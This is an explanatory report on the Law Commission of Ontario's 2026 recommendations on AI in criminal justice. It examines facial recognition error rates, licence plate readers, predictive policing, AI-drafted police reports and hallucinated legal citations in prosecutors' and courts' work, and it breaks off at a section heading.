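# The Law Commission of Ontario's 2026 Recommendations on AI in Criminal Justice

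## What did the Law Commission of Ontario recommend, and how did it get there?

The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* makes 29 recommendations on how police, prosecutors, courts and defence lawyers in the Canadian province should use artificial intelligence (AI), and on who should check that they use it properly. The Commission, an independent body that studies the law and proposes changes to it, published this final report on 22 October 2026.

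Police services in Canada have so far decided for themselves which AI tools to use, according to *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (Julie Sobowale, CBA National Magazine, 2026). The Law Commission of Ontario wants the province to replace those separate choices with common rules. According to its *Project Overview*, these would include a provincial statute, a way to sort AI systems by risk, a public list of the systems in use and a dedicated body to supervise them. The Commission also wants special rules for evidence created or altered by AI, and more help for accused people who face such evidence. Most of this needs action by the Ontario government. Some of it falls to Legal Aid Ontario, which funds lawyers for people who cannot afford them, and changes to the rules of evidence would also need the federal government.

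The Commission's remit covers police, prosecutors, courts and the defence, but early press coverage gave differing impressions of whom the recommendations concern. In *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice*, published in the legal newspaper Law Times, Jacqueline So (2026) used a subheading that mentioned only "Crowns and courts" (Crowns are public prosecutors), though she later listed police, defence counsel and legal aid among those who would get guidance. Law360 Canada's *Ontario urged to regulate AI use in criminal justice sector* opened with a sentence about police surveillance and privacy. The remit is broad because a match that software finds for a detective can become part of the Crown's case. Defence counsel then has to answer that evidence, and a judge has to decide how much weight to give it.

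### An adviser with no power to legislate

The Commission dates from 2008 and has a small staff at Osgoode Hall Law School, part of York University in Toronto. Its Board of Governors has included deputy attorneys general (the most senior civil servants in the province's justice ministry), law deans, judges of the Ontario Court of Appeal, and leading lawyers and academics (Law Commission of Ontario, *Our Team*, 2025). Its three funders, none of which is a ministry or police service, are the Law Foundation of Ontario, which makes grants to legal causes; the Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers; and Osgoode Hall Law School (Thomas and Fritsch, *Introduction and Summary*, 2025).

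The Commission's recommendations are not binding. They take effect only if a body with the power to act adopts them, such as the legislature by passing a bill or a police board by changing its policy. In 2024, the Commission made a submission to the Ontario government on Bill 194, which created the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 (EDSTA), the provincial statute on public-sector AI. In its final report, the Commission recommends that the government either amend EDSTA or pass complementary laws.

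### The path of a criminal case

AI can enter a criminal case at almost any point, and the safeguards differ from one point to the next.

A case usually starts with a police investigation. Officers interview witnesses, collect video and search phones or houses. Many searches require a warrant from a judge or a justice of the peace (a judicial officer who deals with warrants, bail and minor offences). That requirement rests on the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that has limited what the state may do to people since 1982. Among other things, the Charter protects people against unreasonable searches and arbitrary detention and guarantees equality before the law and a fair trial. A court can strike down a statute that violates the Charter and can exclude evidence that police obtained by breaching it.

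In Ontario, police can lay a charge when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a person has committed an offence. In British Columbia and Quebec, a prosecutor approves the charge first. The case then passes to a public prosecutor, known as the Crown. Most Crowns in Ontario work for the provincial Attorney General, though a separate federal service prosecutes most drug offences. The Crown proceeds with a charge only if there is a reasonable prospect of conviction and a prosecution is in the public interest.

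Bail comes next. Police may release the accused or bring them before a justice, normally within 24 hours. The justice decides whether to release them until trial and on what conditions, and can order detention to ensure they return to court, to protect the public, or to maintain confidence in the administration of justice. The first two grounds require a prediction of what the accused will do, which risk-scoring software offers.

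Before trial, the Crown must give the accused the relevant material it holds, including material that weakens its own case. The Supreme Court of Canada set out this duty, called disclosure, in *R. v. Stinchcombe* in 1991, because an accused person cannot fully answer a charge without knowing what the investigators found. Defence lawyers depend heavily on disclosure because they lack the investigative resources of the police. If nobody tells them that software picked out their client's face from a video, they have no reason to ask how often that software is wrong.

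At trial, the Crown must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge rules on admissibility (which evidence the court may consider), and then the judge, or a jury in some serious cases, decides what that evidence proves. Most criminal cases stay in the Ontario Court of Justice, and the most serious go to the Superior Court of Justice. If the verdict is guilty, the judge sets the sentence, sometimes with the help of a report on the offender's background and risk of reoffending. Either side can appeal. But many cases never reach trial because the accused pleads guilty or the Crown withdraws the charge, so no court fully tests the evidence.

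### Why two governments are involved

The Constitution Act, 1867 gives the federal Parliament power over criminal law and procedure. It gives the provinces the administration of justice, which includes policing and running the courts. The founders wanted one criminal law for the whole country. John A. Macdonald, later the first prime minister, argued in 1865 that letting each state have its own criminal code was a defect of the American system. Theft is therefore the same offence in Toronto and Vancouver, but Ontario employs most of the Crown prosecutors in its courtrooms, maintains the courthouses and sets standards for local police.

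This division limits what Ontario can do about AI alone. The province can legislate on the systems that municipal and provincial police buy, and on how its own ministries use them. It cannot change the rules of evidence for trials under the federal Criminal Code, and an Ontario statute would not govern the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force. The Commission's proposals reflect these limits. It recommended provincial legislation for most subjects, but for AI evidence, according to So, it asked for a joint federal-provincial committee, a slower process whose outcome Ontario does not control. The committee would have to consult and then recommend its own safeguards.

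### From the Issue Papers to the final report

The work behind the project goes back to at least 2020. An earlier version of the Law Commission of Ontario's *Project Overview* listed a 2020 study of algorithms in American criminal justice, a 2021 case study of software for interpreting DNA evidence in Canadian courts, and 2022 terms of reference for the present project. Sobowale dated the project's start to 2025, when the Commission first put it out for consultation.

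In April 2025 the Commission released an introduction and four consultation papers, called Issue Papers, that together cover a criminal case from start to finish. *Use of AI by Law Enforcement* (Fritsch, 2025) covers policing. Armando D'Andrea of Legal Aid Ontario and the law professor Gideon Christian wrote about bail, sentencing and the risk of reoffending. For trials and appeals, the Commission paired Paula Thompson, an official of the Ministry of the Attorney General, with Eric Neubauer, a defence lawyer. *AI and Systemic Oversight Mechanisms* (McPhail, Pratt and Singh, 2025) covers oversight of the whole system. McPhail worked for the province's privacy commissioner, Pratt for Legal Aid Ontario and Singh for the Ontario Human Rights Commission.

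The Issue Papers were meant to prompt debate. Thomas and Fritsch wrote that the papers contained questions for policymakers but no final or specific recommendations. The papers also carried a disclaimer that their contents did not necessarily represent the views of the Commission, its funders or its advisers. A position in an Issue Paper is therefore weak evidence of what the Commission decided eighteen months later.

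The Commission invited written submissions until 7 July 2025 from lawyers, industry, academics, officials, advocacy groups and any Ontarian with an interest in the criminal courts. It also held two roundtables. The first met in Vancouver on 26 June 2025, with funding from the Law Commission of Canada, and dealt with police use of facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with stored faces and returns likely matches. The second met in Toronto on 14 August and dealt with AI evidence. Fritsch (2025), in *AI Evidence in Criminal Justice*, counted 32 participants in Toronto, including representatives of the judiciary, both levels of government, police, Crowns, defence counsel, and human rights and privacy agencies. They talked for half a day under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

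The Commission heard from more than 1,400 people across Ontario in all, according to CBA National Magazine. Roundtables of about thirty people can account for only a small part of that number. The final report took longer than the Commission had planned. In Law360 Canada's *Law Commission of Ontario seeking answers on use of AI in criminal justice*, Fritsch gave a target of late 2025 or early 2026 for the final recommendations.

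An advisory committee supported the project. The thirteen members whom the Commission now lists come from these kinds of institution:

- the Toronto police
- the provincial ministries responsible for prosecutions, courts and policing
- the office of the Chief Justice of the Superior Court
- Legal Aid Ontario
- the Canadian Civil Liberties Association
- three universities

The membership changed. The list that Thomas and Fritsch printed in April 2025 had nobody from Legal Aid Ontario or the Civil Liberties Association. It included an adviser from the Canadian Human Rights Commission who is not on the later list. Neither list includes anyone from a company that makes AI systems or from an Indigenous organisation.

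### What "broad consensus" can show

The Law Commission of Ontario found "broad consensus" among the people it consulted, despite their differences, on the need for clear legal standards, meaningful oversight and safeguards for responsible use. This is believable, partly because agreeing to such general goals commits people to very little. A police chief and a civil liberties lawyer can both want a clear standard for facial recognition but disagree completely about whether that standard should allow officers to scan a crowd.

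Participants in the Toronto roundtable agreed that Canada should not wait for case law to settle how AI evidence should be treated, since litigation runs years behind the technology and the Crown has more resources to litigate than the defence. They thought the existing statutes on electronic records were poorly suited to AI evidence. They also accepted that AI could do good, for instance in finding missing people. Fritsch reported that they discussed whether the Crown should meet a stricter standard than the defence when it relies on AI, but reached no settled answer. He also warned readers not to take any position in his account as a consensus view, which is somewhat at odds with his description of the shared assumptions.

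Consultation is a good way to learn where a system is failing. Crowns, duty counsel and court staff know which procedures break down under pressure, and they can often predict which reforms their own institutions would resist. But participants volunteer or are invited, so they are not a representative sample of Ontarians, and a total of 1,400 measures the consultation's reach rather than agreement. Consultation also cannot establish how often a facial recognition system picks out the wrong person, or whether a public registry would change what police buy, because those questions require tests and records.

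Some contributors also had a stake in the outcome. Legal Aid Ontario staff co-wrote two of the four Issue Papers, and the agency gained a seat on the advisory committee. The Commission later recommended, according to So, that the Ministry of the Attorney General give Legal Aid Ontario more money. The ministry, which would provide that money, also had representatives on the committee. The argument for the funding has to rest on what defence lawyers cannot afford to do now, and the number of people who favoured it adds little.

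### The six groups of recommendations

The Law Commission of Ontario arranges its 29 recommendations in six groups.

| Group | Numbers | What the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | 1–3 | One "responsible AI" framework for the province's whole criminal justice system |
| Legislation | 4–9 | A provincial statute with the same baseline requirements for every institution |
| Risk management | 10–15 | Categories of risk, with uses and precautions to match |
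| Oversight, assessment and procurement | 16–20 | A supervisory body, a public AI registry, standard risk assessments and rules for buying systems |
| AI evidence | 21–24 | Dedicated rules for evidence that AI has created or enhanced |
| Access to justice and capacity | 25–29 | Means for accused people and their lawyers to respond to AI, and better-equipped justice institutions |

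## How do police use AI, and how does it go wrong?

Police use AI to match faces and licence plates, forecast crime and, more recently, draft reports. Facial recognition and licence plate readers compare camera images with a list police already hold. Predictive policing software uses past data to estimate where crime will occur or who will be involved. Generative AI can turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. Police are the main adopters of AI in Canadian criminal justice, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Canada* (2026), a University of Oxford overview current to June 2026, but the public knows little about how widely they use it.

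In the executive summary that So quoted, the Commission said that many AI technologies can improve public safety and police investigations. It also said that predictive policing, facial recognition and generative AI have "proven risks" to human rights, privacy and fair procedure, and that these risks affect racialized and low-income communities most. The evidence for both claims is much stronger for some tools than for others.

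### How facial recognition works

An investigator starts with an image of an unknown person, often a still from a shop's security camera. Facial recognition software finds the face, and a neural network (a program trained on millions of example photographs) converts it into a template, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network to produce more similar lists for photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people. Blur, darkness, a turned head or ten years of ageing make the template less reliable.

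The software then compares that template with every template in a gallery, such as a police database of mugshots, and calculates a similarity score for each pair. A higher score means the two templates are more similar by the software's measure, but a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the images show the same person. Police or the vendor choose a threshold, and every photograph that scores above it goes onto a candidate list. Some systems instead return a fixed number of candidates, such as the top 20, whatever their scores, so they produce a list even when the gallery has no photograph of the person police are trying to identify.

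An analyst compares the candidates with the original image and decides whether to give the investigator a name. Police services present this step as an important safeguard, but people are not very good at it. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues gave participants candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better. Specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups, so accuracy depends heavily on who reviews the list.

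The searches described so far start after an incident and compare one face with a large gallery of stored photographs. In live facial recognition, cameras scan everyone who passes, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people police want to find. An analyst can take days over a stored search, but officers who receive a live alert may have seconds before the person walks away. Live scanning also includes many people who are not suspects. Police in England and Wales scanned more than 4.6 million faces this way in 2024, according to CBA National Magazine.

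### Why a tiny error rate produces many false candidates

Suppose a gallery holds *N* people and the software wrongly matches two different people with probability *f*. A search then returns about *N × f* false candidates on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. Even a very small *f* can produce many false candidates when *N* is in the millions.

The numbers in this example are invented. A police service runs 2,000 searches a year against a gallery of 1 million people. In half of the searches, the gallery contains the person in the image.

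| Threshold | False matches per comparison | False candidates per year | Right people found, out of 1,000 | Share of candidates who are the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1 in 1 million | 2,000 | 900 | 31% |
| Medium | 1 in 10 million | 200 | 800 | 80% |
| Strict | 1 in 100 million | 20 | 600 | 97% |

A stricter threshold removes false candidates, but it also loses real ones. The strict setting misses 400 of the 1,000 people it could have found. A bigger gallery produces more false matches at any given threshold, since twice as many faces give twice as many chances of one. Searches for people who are not in the gallery are the most dangerous, because every candidate is the wrong person. At the loose setting, about 63% of those searches return at least one name. The analyst cannot know beforehand whether the person is in the gallery.

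In a crowd, false alerts can outnumber correct ones because wanted people are rare. In an example, again with invented numbers, 100,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. If the software wrongly flags one passer-by in 1,000, it flags about 100 people by mistake. If it also finds 18 of the 20 wanted people, only 15% of its alerts are correct. A stricter threshold that wrongly flags one in 10,000 and finds 16 of the 20 would raise that to 62%.

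Real systems can do much better than this. London's Metropolitan Police reported that it scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and received about 2,000 alerts, ten of them false. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure precisely any difference in error rates between racial groups, but they are a good reason to investigate whether one exists.

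### Where Canadian police use it

More police services in southern Ontario are using facial recognition to search stored photographs. Peel and York regional police have used software from the French company Idemia since May 2024, and Biometric Update's *Canadian police expand use of facial recognition with new Idemia contract* described a C$1.18 million deal that extended it to neighbouring Halton. The Halton system went live in late 2025. The three services share a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots and tattoo images, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia facial recognition goes live for Canadian regional police service*. Halton police ruled out live surveillance, scanning crowds and collecting images from the internet. They will destroy a mugshot if the charges ended without a conviction, such as when the Crown withdrew them, but the person has to apply, so people who don't know to ask may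 stay in the gallery.

Ottawa plans to join the same network. Its police board approved the first phase on 22 June 2026, and Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition* (2026) put the total cost at C$1.26 million over five years. Five analysts will have access to the software, and more than one of them will review each possible match independently. The first phase is preparation, including legal reviews, a privacy assessment, training and written procedures. But the motion before the Ottawa Police Service Board (2026) covered joining the network as well as starting that phase, so the board had to decide whether to join before it could read the privacy assessment.

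Edmonton has gone further than any of these. From 3 December 2025, up to 50 of its officers wore body cameras with facial recognition from Axon, the American company that makes the Taser. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) called this the world's first police test of the product. The software compared faces in the officers' recordings with a watchlist of 6,341 people whom police had flagged as, for example, violent, armed or likely to escape. A second list held 724 people with serious warrants, according to Daily Excelsior's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Officers on patrol did not learn of matches, which staff at the station checked afterwards. A police superintendent quoted by Police1 said staff would also look at the effects of darkness and cold.

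Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that a fault stopped the matching in the Edmonton trial for a week. Police asked for a three-week extension. Alberta's privacy commissioner said police had not obtained approval. Police told Biometric Update that the regulations required them to submit a privacy assessment but not to wait for a reply. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis. Ben Henderson, chair of the city's police commission, disagreed and said he expected a report from police before they took any further action.

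Edmonton Police Service had earlier promised not to use its mugshot-search software as a "public surveillance tool". The body cameras ran a separate system, so the trial did not strictly break that promise. But Edmonton police did move from searching for a suspect after a crime to checking whoever stood in front of an officer. Ottawa is buying Axon cameras too, and its police have stated in the project's list of risks that they will not use facial recognition with them.

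Police in Calgary, Halifax, Toronto, Vancouver and elsewhere in Canada reportedly used Clearview AI, a service that searches photographs copied from the internet, before privacy regulators found that the service broke the law.

### How accurate is it, and for whom?

Vendors and police often cite rankings from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July 2026, Idemia's latest algorithm had the fourth-lowest miss rate in NIST's test on a gallery of 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update. NIST set each algorithm to produce false positives in 3 of every 1,000 searches for people who were not in the gallery, then measured how often it missed people who were. That false positive rate is stricter than the strict setting in the invented table, and the gallery is twelve times as large.

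The ranking is good evidence that Idemia makes a strong product, but it gives a court much weaker evidence about a particular match in Halton. The test compared mugshots with other mugshots, which police take at close range in decent light, whereas an investigator may have only a blurred face from a ceiling camera. Police can also choose a looser threshold than NIST did, and they may run an older version of the software.

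Facial recognition makes more errors for some racial groups than for others. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. When comparing pairs of photographs, many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Among American police photographs, the highest rates were for Native Americans, which is troubling for Canada, where Indigenous people are overrepresented in prisons. But the gap varied a lot between algorithms, and some of the most accurate ones showed little difference between groups when searching a gallery of photographs for a match.

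More recent British tests show how much the threshold matters. In 2023, the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the live facial recognition system that the Metropolitan Police uses and found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the recommended threshold. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly flagged Black people more often. In December 2025, the laboratory reported much worse results for a different algorithm, which British police use to search stored mugshots. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the gallery returned a false candidate 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women.

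British police leaders had already tried a higher threshold, which reduced the bias, but they reversed the change after forces complained about losing leads. According to *The Guardian*, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been false and others would have helped to solve crimes, but those percentages alone don't show how many of each there were.

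*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the source of a widely repeated error rate of 35% for Black women. The study measured how often software guessed a person's gender wrongly, which is a different task from matching two photographs, so the figure does not belong in this debate.

There are no comparable public figures for Canadian police searches, and the British figures do not apply directly because the software, photographs and population differ. Halton police said they would track every search request and its result. If they published totals, Ontarians could at least see how many searches produced a candidate, how many candidates analysts rejected and how many turned out to be wrong.

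### How a false match becomes an arrest

The best-known American case shows how a false match can get past human checks. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a poor-quality still from the shop's camera to an old driver's licence photograph of Williams. Investigators put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody.

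The line-up was not separate evidence, because facial recognition searches for people who resemble the culprit, and an innocent person it finds will often look like the culprit to a witness too. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a facial recognition match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They need independent evidence that links the person to the crime.

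*Arrested by AI* (*The Washington Post*, 2025) counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after false facial recognition matches. It also found 15 police departments, in 12 states, that had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence against them. The count of wrongful arrests is a minimum, because reporters could find only cases that had left a record and many departments released no details. It doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches American police ran.

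Canada has no public count of such arrests. This could mean that Canadian police have been careful, since most started later and wrote stricter rules, or that accused people never learned that software had picked them out. Ottawa's police chief told the board that a result "does not confirm identity on its own". That rule is sensible, but it would not by itself have prevented the Detroit line-up.

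### Does facial recognition solve crimes?

Police argue that facial recognition helps them identify people, and they have a reasonable case. Without it, a detective with a photograph and no name has to show it to colleagues, scroll through mugshots or publish it, all of which take time and can also lead to the wrong person. When Peel police announced their system, they said it would make mugshot searches faster "with less human error", Voice Online reported. The Metropolitan Police credited live facial recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025.

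Toronto police supplied some of the few Canadian figures on facial recognition. In a 2019 report to their board, they counted about 1,500 searches between March and December 2018. About 60% produced a possible match, and police said about 80% of those matches led them to identify an offender. These figures suggest the software was useful to detectives, but they come only from the police and do not show how many of the people identified were convicted, or how many cases detectives would have solved without it.

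To answer that last question, researchers have to compare places or cases with and without the software. *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (Johnson and colleagues, 2024) followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It found that after police adopted facial recognition, felony violence and homicide fell relative to other cities, and racial disparities in arrests for violent crime did not grow. An earlier study led by Johnson, *Facial Recognition Systems in Policing and Racial Disparities in Arrests* (2022), had linked the technology to higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people.

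Neither study can fully separate the effect of the software from that of other changes a police department may make at the same time, such as hiring analysts or installing more cameras. There is decent evidence that facial recognition produces leads but only weak evidence that it reduces crime. For Canada, there is almost no evidence beyond what police services have chosen to report.

### Licence plate readers

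A licence plate reader photographs passing cars, converts the image of each plate into text and checks it against a list, such as one of stolen vehicles or missing people. Police mount the cameras on patrol cars or beside roads. A reader can also store the time and place it photographed every plate, including those that match nothing on the list. With enough cameras, these records show where a driver goes to work, worship or see a doctor.

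Licence plate readers can misread a character or check plates against an outdated list. They can also flag the wrong car after reading its plate correctly. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a woman and four girls at gunpoint because their car had the same plate number as a stolen motorcycle from Montana. The officers could have seen from the alert that neither the vehicle type nor the state matched.

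The Ontario Provincial Police (OPP) has been fitting licence plate readers across its front-line cruisers since the early 2020s. Ontario's privacy commissioner advises police to delete records of plates that match nothing as soon as they can. American police use these readers much more widely. About 140,000 are in use in the United States, according to CBA National Magazine, and more than 50 cities cancelled their contracts with the main supplier, Flock Safety, in 2026 amid concern about surveillance.

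Licence plate readers clearly help police find particular stolen cars, but it is harder to show that they reduce crime. Lum, Hibdon and colleagues (2011), in *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots*, randomly assigned patrols with readers to some high-crime areas of two Virginia jurisdictions and found no significant effect on crime. That trial used only a handful of cars, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a dense network of fixed cameras. Judging the Ontario programme would require the number of plates scanned, the share of alerts that were wrong, and how long police kept scans that produced no alert.

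### Predictive policing

Predictive software can forecast where crime is likely or assess people. Vancouver police use a place-based system called GeoDASH, which they launched across the city in 2017. It uses past police data to mark areas and times with a high risk of break-ins, so that patrols can go there first.

The main criticism is that forecasting software learns from police records, which partly reflect where police have patrolled. If two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but police have patrolled one twice as heavily and recorded twice as many offences there, the software will rank that neighbourhood first. Police then send more patrols, which find more offences, and the new records seem to confirm the forecast. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran a commercial algorithm on drug records from Oakland, California. It would have sent police to Black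 residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

This feedback is probably weaker for break-ins, because victims usually report them whether or not a patrol car was nearby, whereas police often discover drug offences themselves. GeoDASH therefore avoids the worst of the problem, though people who distrust the police may report fewer crimes of any kind.

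Studies disagree on whether the forecasts work. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015) found that patrols in Los Angeles reduced crime by 7.4% on average when they followed an algorithm's maps. Some of the researchers had founded the company that sold the algorithm. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (Sankin and Mattu, 2023) found that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions the same company made for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The Los Angeles trial has the stronger design because it compared the algorithm with human analysts on randomly chosen days, but a city that buys the software may not get the same result.

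It is harder to determine how Canadian police use software that assesses individuals. A laboratory that Saskatoon police founded with the University of Saskatchewan in 2015 has studied potential victims, examining risk factors among missing young people. As of June 2026, it was considering adding social media data. Calgary police and the OPP use Gotham, a data-analysis system from the American company Palantir. The Blavatnik School of Government noted that Gotham can identify people who might be involved in future crime, but this does not establish that either force uses it that way. The OPP has declined to disclose how it uses Gotham, citing the confidentiality of its investigations.

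### Police reports drafted by AI

Software can transcribe body-camera audio and pass the text to a language model, which drafts a report in the usual police style. The officer corrects the draft, adds what the microphone missed and signs it. *Law Enforcement Use of AI* (Fritsch, April 2025) listed automated police reports among the tools that forces outside Canada used. By June 2026, New Brunswick police were reportedly creating reports from body-camera recordings.

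Ottawa's stated plans are more modest. *AI is coming to the Ottawa Police Service* (Helmer, 2026) describes a policy under which police would use AI to transcribe incident reports. A transcript is meant to record every word, whereas drafting a report also involves choosing what to include and putting it in order. A bad transcript is easier to catch because anyone can check it against the recording.

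In late 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing AI software that drafts police reports when it wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. The Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. An officer will notice an error this obvious, but may miss a dropped "not" or a threat attributed to the wrong person. Reading a fluent draft first may also change what the officer remembers.

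The main promised benefit of AI-drafted reports is time. A sergeant in Heber City estimated that they save six to eight hours a week. *No Man's Hand* (Adams et al., 2024), a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports at one American police department, found no significant reduction in writing time. It did not settle whether the reports were more accurate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, found in 2025 that Axon's product did not keep the original AI draft, so nobody can later tell which sentences in a report came from the AI.

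There are no public figures on how many Canadian police reports began as AI drafts or how often officers corrected them. This matters because a Crown prosecutor deciding whether to proceed with a charge or oppose bail often reads the officer's report before anyone has watched the video.

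## How do Crown prosecutors and courts use AI, and how does it go wrong?

Prosecutors and courts in Canada use AI mostly for work with text, such as legal research, drafting, translation and transcripts. Almost all the documented examples come from outside Ontario. The main danger is an error that nobody notices, such as a citation to a case that does not exist or a summary that leaves out an important sentence. Canadian criminal courts do not yet appear to use AI to predict who will reoffend or miss a court date. American courts have for years used scoring software to make these predictions, and their experience has shaped much of the Canadian debate.

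### What prosecutors use

CBA National Magazine reported in November 2026 that Crown prosecutors may use pre-approved prompts (instructions to the AI) in the AI assistant Microsoft Copilot to draft legal memos and do research. Pre-approval lets an office test the wording before many lawyers rely on it. But the same prompt can produce a sound memo for one file and a faulty one for another, and Microsoft can change the software after the office has tested it.

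The magazine described this as Canadian practice without naming a province, so Ontario's Crowns may not work this way. They probably have access to Copilot, since most of them are provincial civil servants. It is the only AI assistant that most Ontario civil servants may use, and more than 15,000 of them used it every week by late 2025, according to Global News' *Ontario Public Service has highest Copilot use in Canada* (2025). But the government's examples of good uses were monitoring the media and drafting news releases, where a mistake does much less harm than at a bail hearing.

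According to the Blavatnik School of Government, prosecutors in Canada made limited use of AI as of June 2026. The federal prosecution service said in its 2020–21 plan that it would explore AI, but its more recent plans do not mention it. Prosecutors have also reportedly relied on software that helps interpret DNA samples, which raises questions about evidence.

### What courts use

Canadian courts use AI for tasks including legal research, drafting, transcripts and help with writing judgments, according to CBA National Magazine. The best-documented example is a pilot project at the Superior Court of Quebec. From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 volunteer judges, about 11% of the court, used nine specialised chatbots that drew on legal texts such as the Criminal Code. The court prevented the chatbots from browsing the web or answering from the underlying model's general knowledge.

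Of the judges who responded, 89% used the chatbots to revise or rephrase text, 63% for translation and 53% for legal research (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Lawyer survey*). The court did not let them use the chatbots to draft rulings or make any part of a decision.

Other Canadian courts have had mixed results with AI. Prince Edward Island tested AI transcription because it was short of stenographers, but the output was not good enough to use even as a rough draft, according to the Action Committee's *Repository of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiatives in Canadian Courts and Tribunals* (current to February 2026). British Columbia's early tests went better, and bad audio caused more trouble than accents. At the Quebec Court of Appeal, several judges tried legal AI software and raised so many concerns that the court barred judges and staff from using it.

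There is no public confirmation that any Ontario court uses AI for these tasks. The Action Committee listed no project from an Ontario court. When Mach sent questions to 51 Canadian courts, Ontario's Court of Appeal and Court of Justice did not take part, and the Superior Court only pointed to its directions for lawyers and litigants. According to Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026), Justice Jill Presser of the Superior Court said in June 2026 that she hoped Ontario would run a pilot like Quebec's. That suggests her court had not started one.

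Individual judges may still be using AI, or encouraging others to. Justice Joseph Kenkel of the Ontario Court of Justice told the same audience that he had suggested both sides in a case use AI to translate key documents, which let them skip a stage of a pretrial application. He also said that people without lawyers understand the legal issues better and make much better submissions after using AI. This is one judge's impression, but it is a reason not to treat AI in court only as a hazard.

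### How errors enter a case file

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Canadian case citations have a regular form, with the parties' names, a year, an abbreviation for the court and a number, so a model can produce a normal-looking citation to a case that never existed. Legal research tools reduce this problem by searching a database of real cases and giving the results to the model. Even then, the model may cite a real case for a point that the judge did not decide.

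Invented cases are the easiest of these errors to catch, because anyone can look up a citation. Justice Fred Myers of the Superior Court would like software to check every document that lawyers file through the court's online portal. That would save a lot of time, but a check that only confirms each case exists would miss lawyers' misdescriptions of real cases.

Omissions are harder to spot. A witness might tell police she is sure the accused was the attacker, then say twenty pages later in the transcript that the street was dark and she mostly saw his jacket. A half-page AI summary might keep the first remark and drop the second. Nothing in the summary would look wrong, and a Crown prosecutor who relied on it could overestimate the chance of a conviction. The defence would still receive the full transcript, but a busy defence lawyer might be reading a summary too.

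The wording of a request can slant a summary. If a prosecutor asks for the evidence that supports a charge, the software will list that evidence, and a colleague who later opens the file may mistake the list for a neutral account. Models also tend to overstate what they summarise. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts and found that AI summaries were far more likely than human ones to make broad claims. A summary that turns "I think it was him" into "she identified him" would be the same kind of error, though witness statements differ from scientific texts and newer models may do better.

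People check AI answers less carefully when earlier ones have been right, which weakens the human review meant to catch these problems. Justice Peter Lauwers of the Court of Appeal cited studies suggesting that people who turn to AI before thinking about a problem understand it poorly and forget the answer, while those who do their own work first and then use AI to check it produce better results. He wants judges to do their own work first, although this saves less time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for using AI.

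### How often does it happen?

The Quebec judges documented fewer than ten hallucinations (false statements that AI presents as fact) in 893 sessions, or about one session in a hundred at most. This is encouraging, but the judges could only count the errors they noticed, and many sessions involved rewording or translation, which gives a chatbot less opportunity to invent a case. The judges were also trained volunteers using restricted tools, so a prosecutor with a heavy workload and an ordinary chatbot might do worse. Even under these conditions, the judges found the chatbots unreliable for specialised research.

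Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested legal research more directly in an American study, *Hallucination-Free?*. They put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and checked the answers by hand. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. AI has improved a lot since the tests were run in 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to today's products. But the study shows that connecting a model to a legal database did not by itself prevent such answers, although the companies had advertised it as a solution.

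In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which law students completed six legal tasks with a specialised legal tool, with a general reasoning model, or without AI. Both tools made the students more productive and improved the quality of their work. Students with the legal tool made about as many hallucination errors as those without AI, while students with the general model made more. These results give Crown offices a good reason to prefer specialised tools for research and to keep general assistants for work that does not depend on citations. The trial did not test whether students missed evidence in a large police file, an error that may matter more in a criminal case.

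### What one judge did about invented cases

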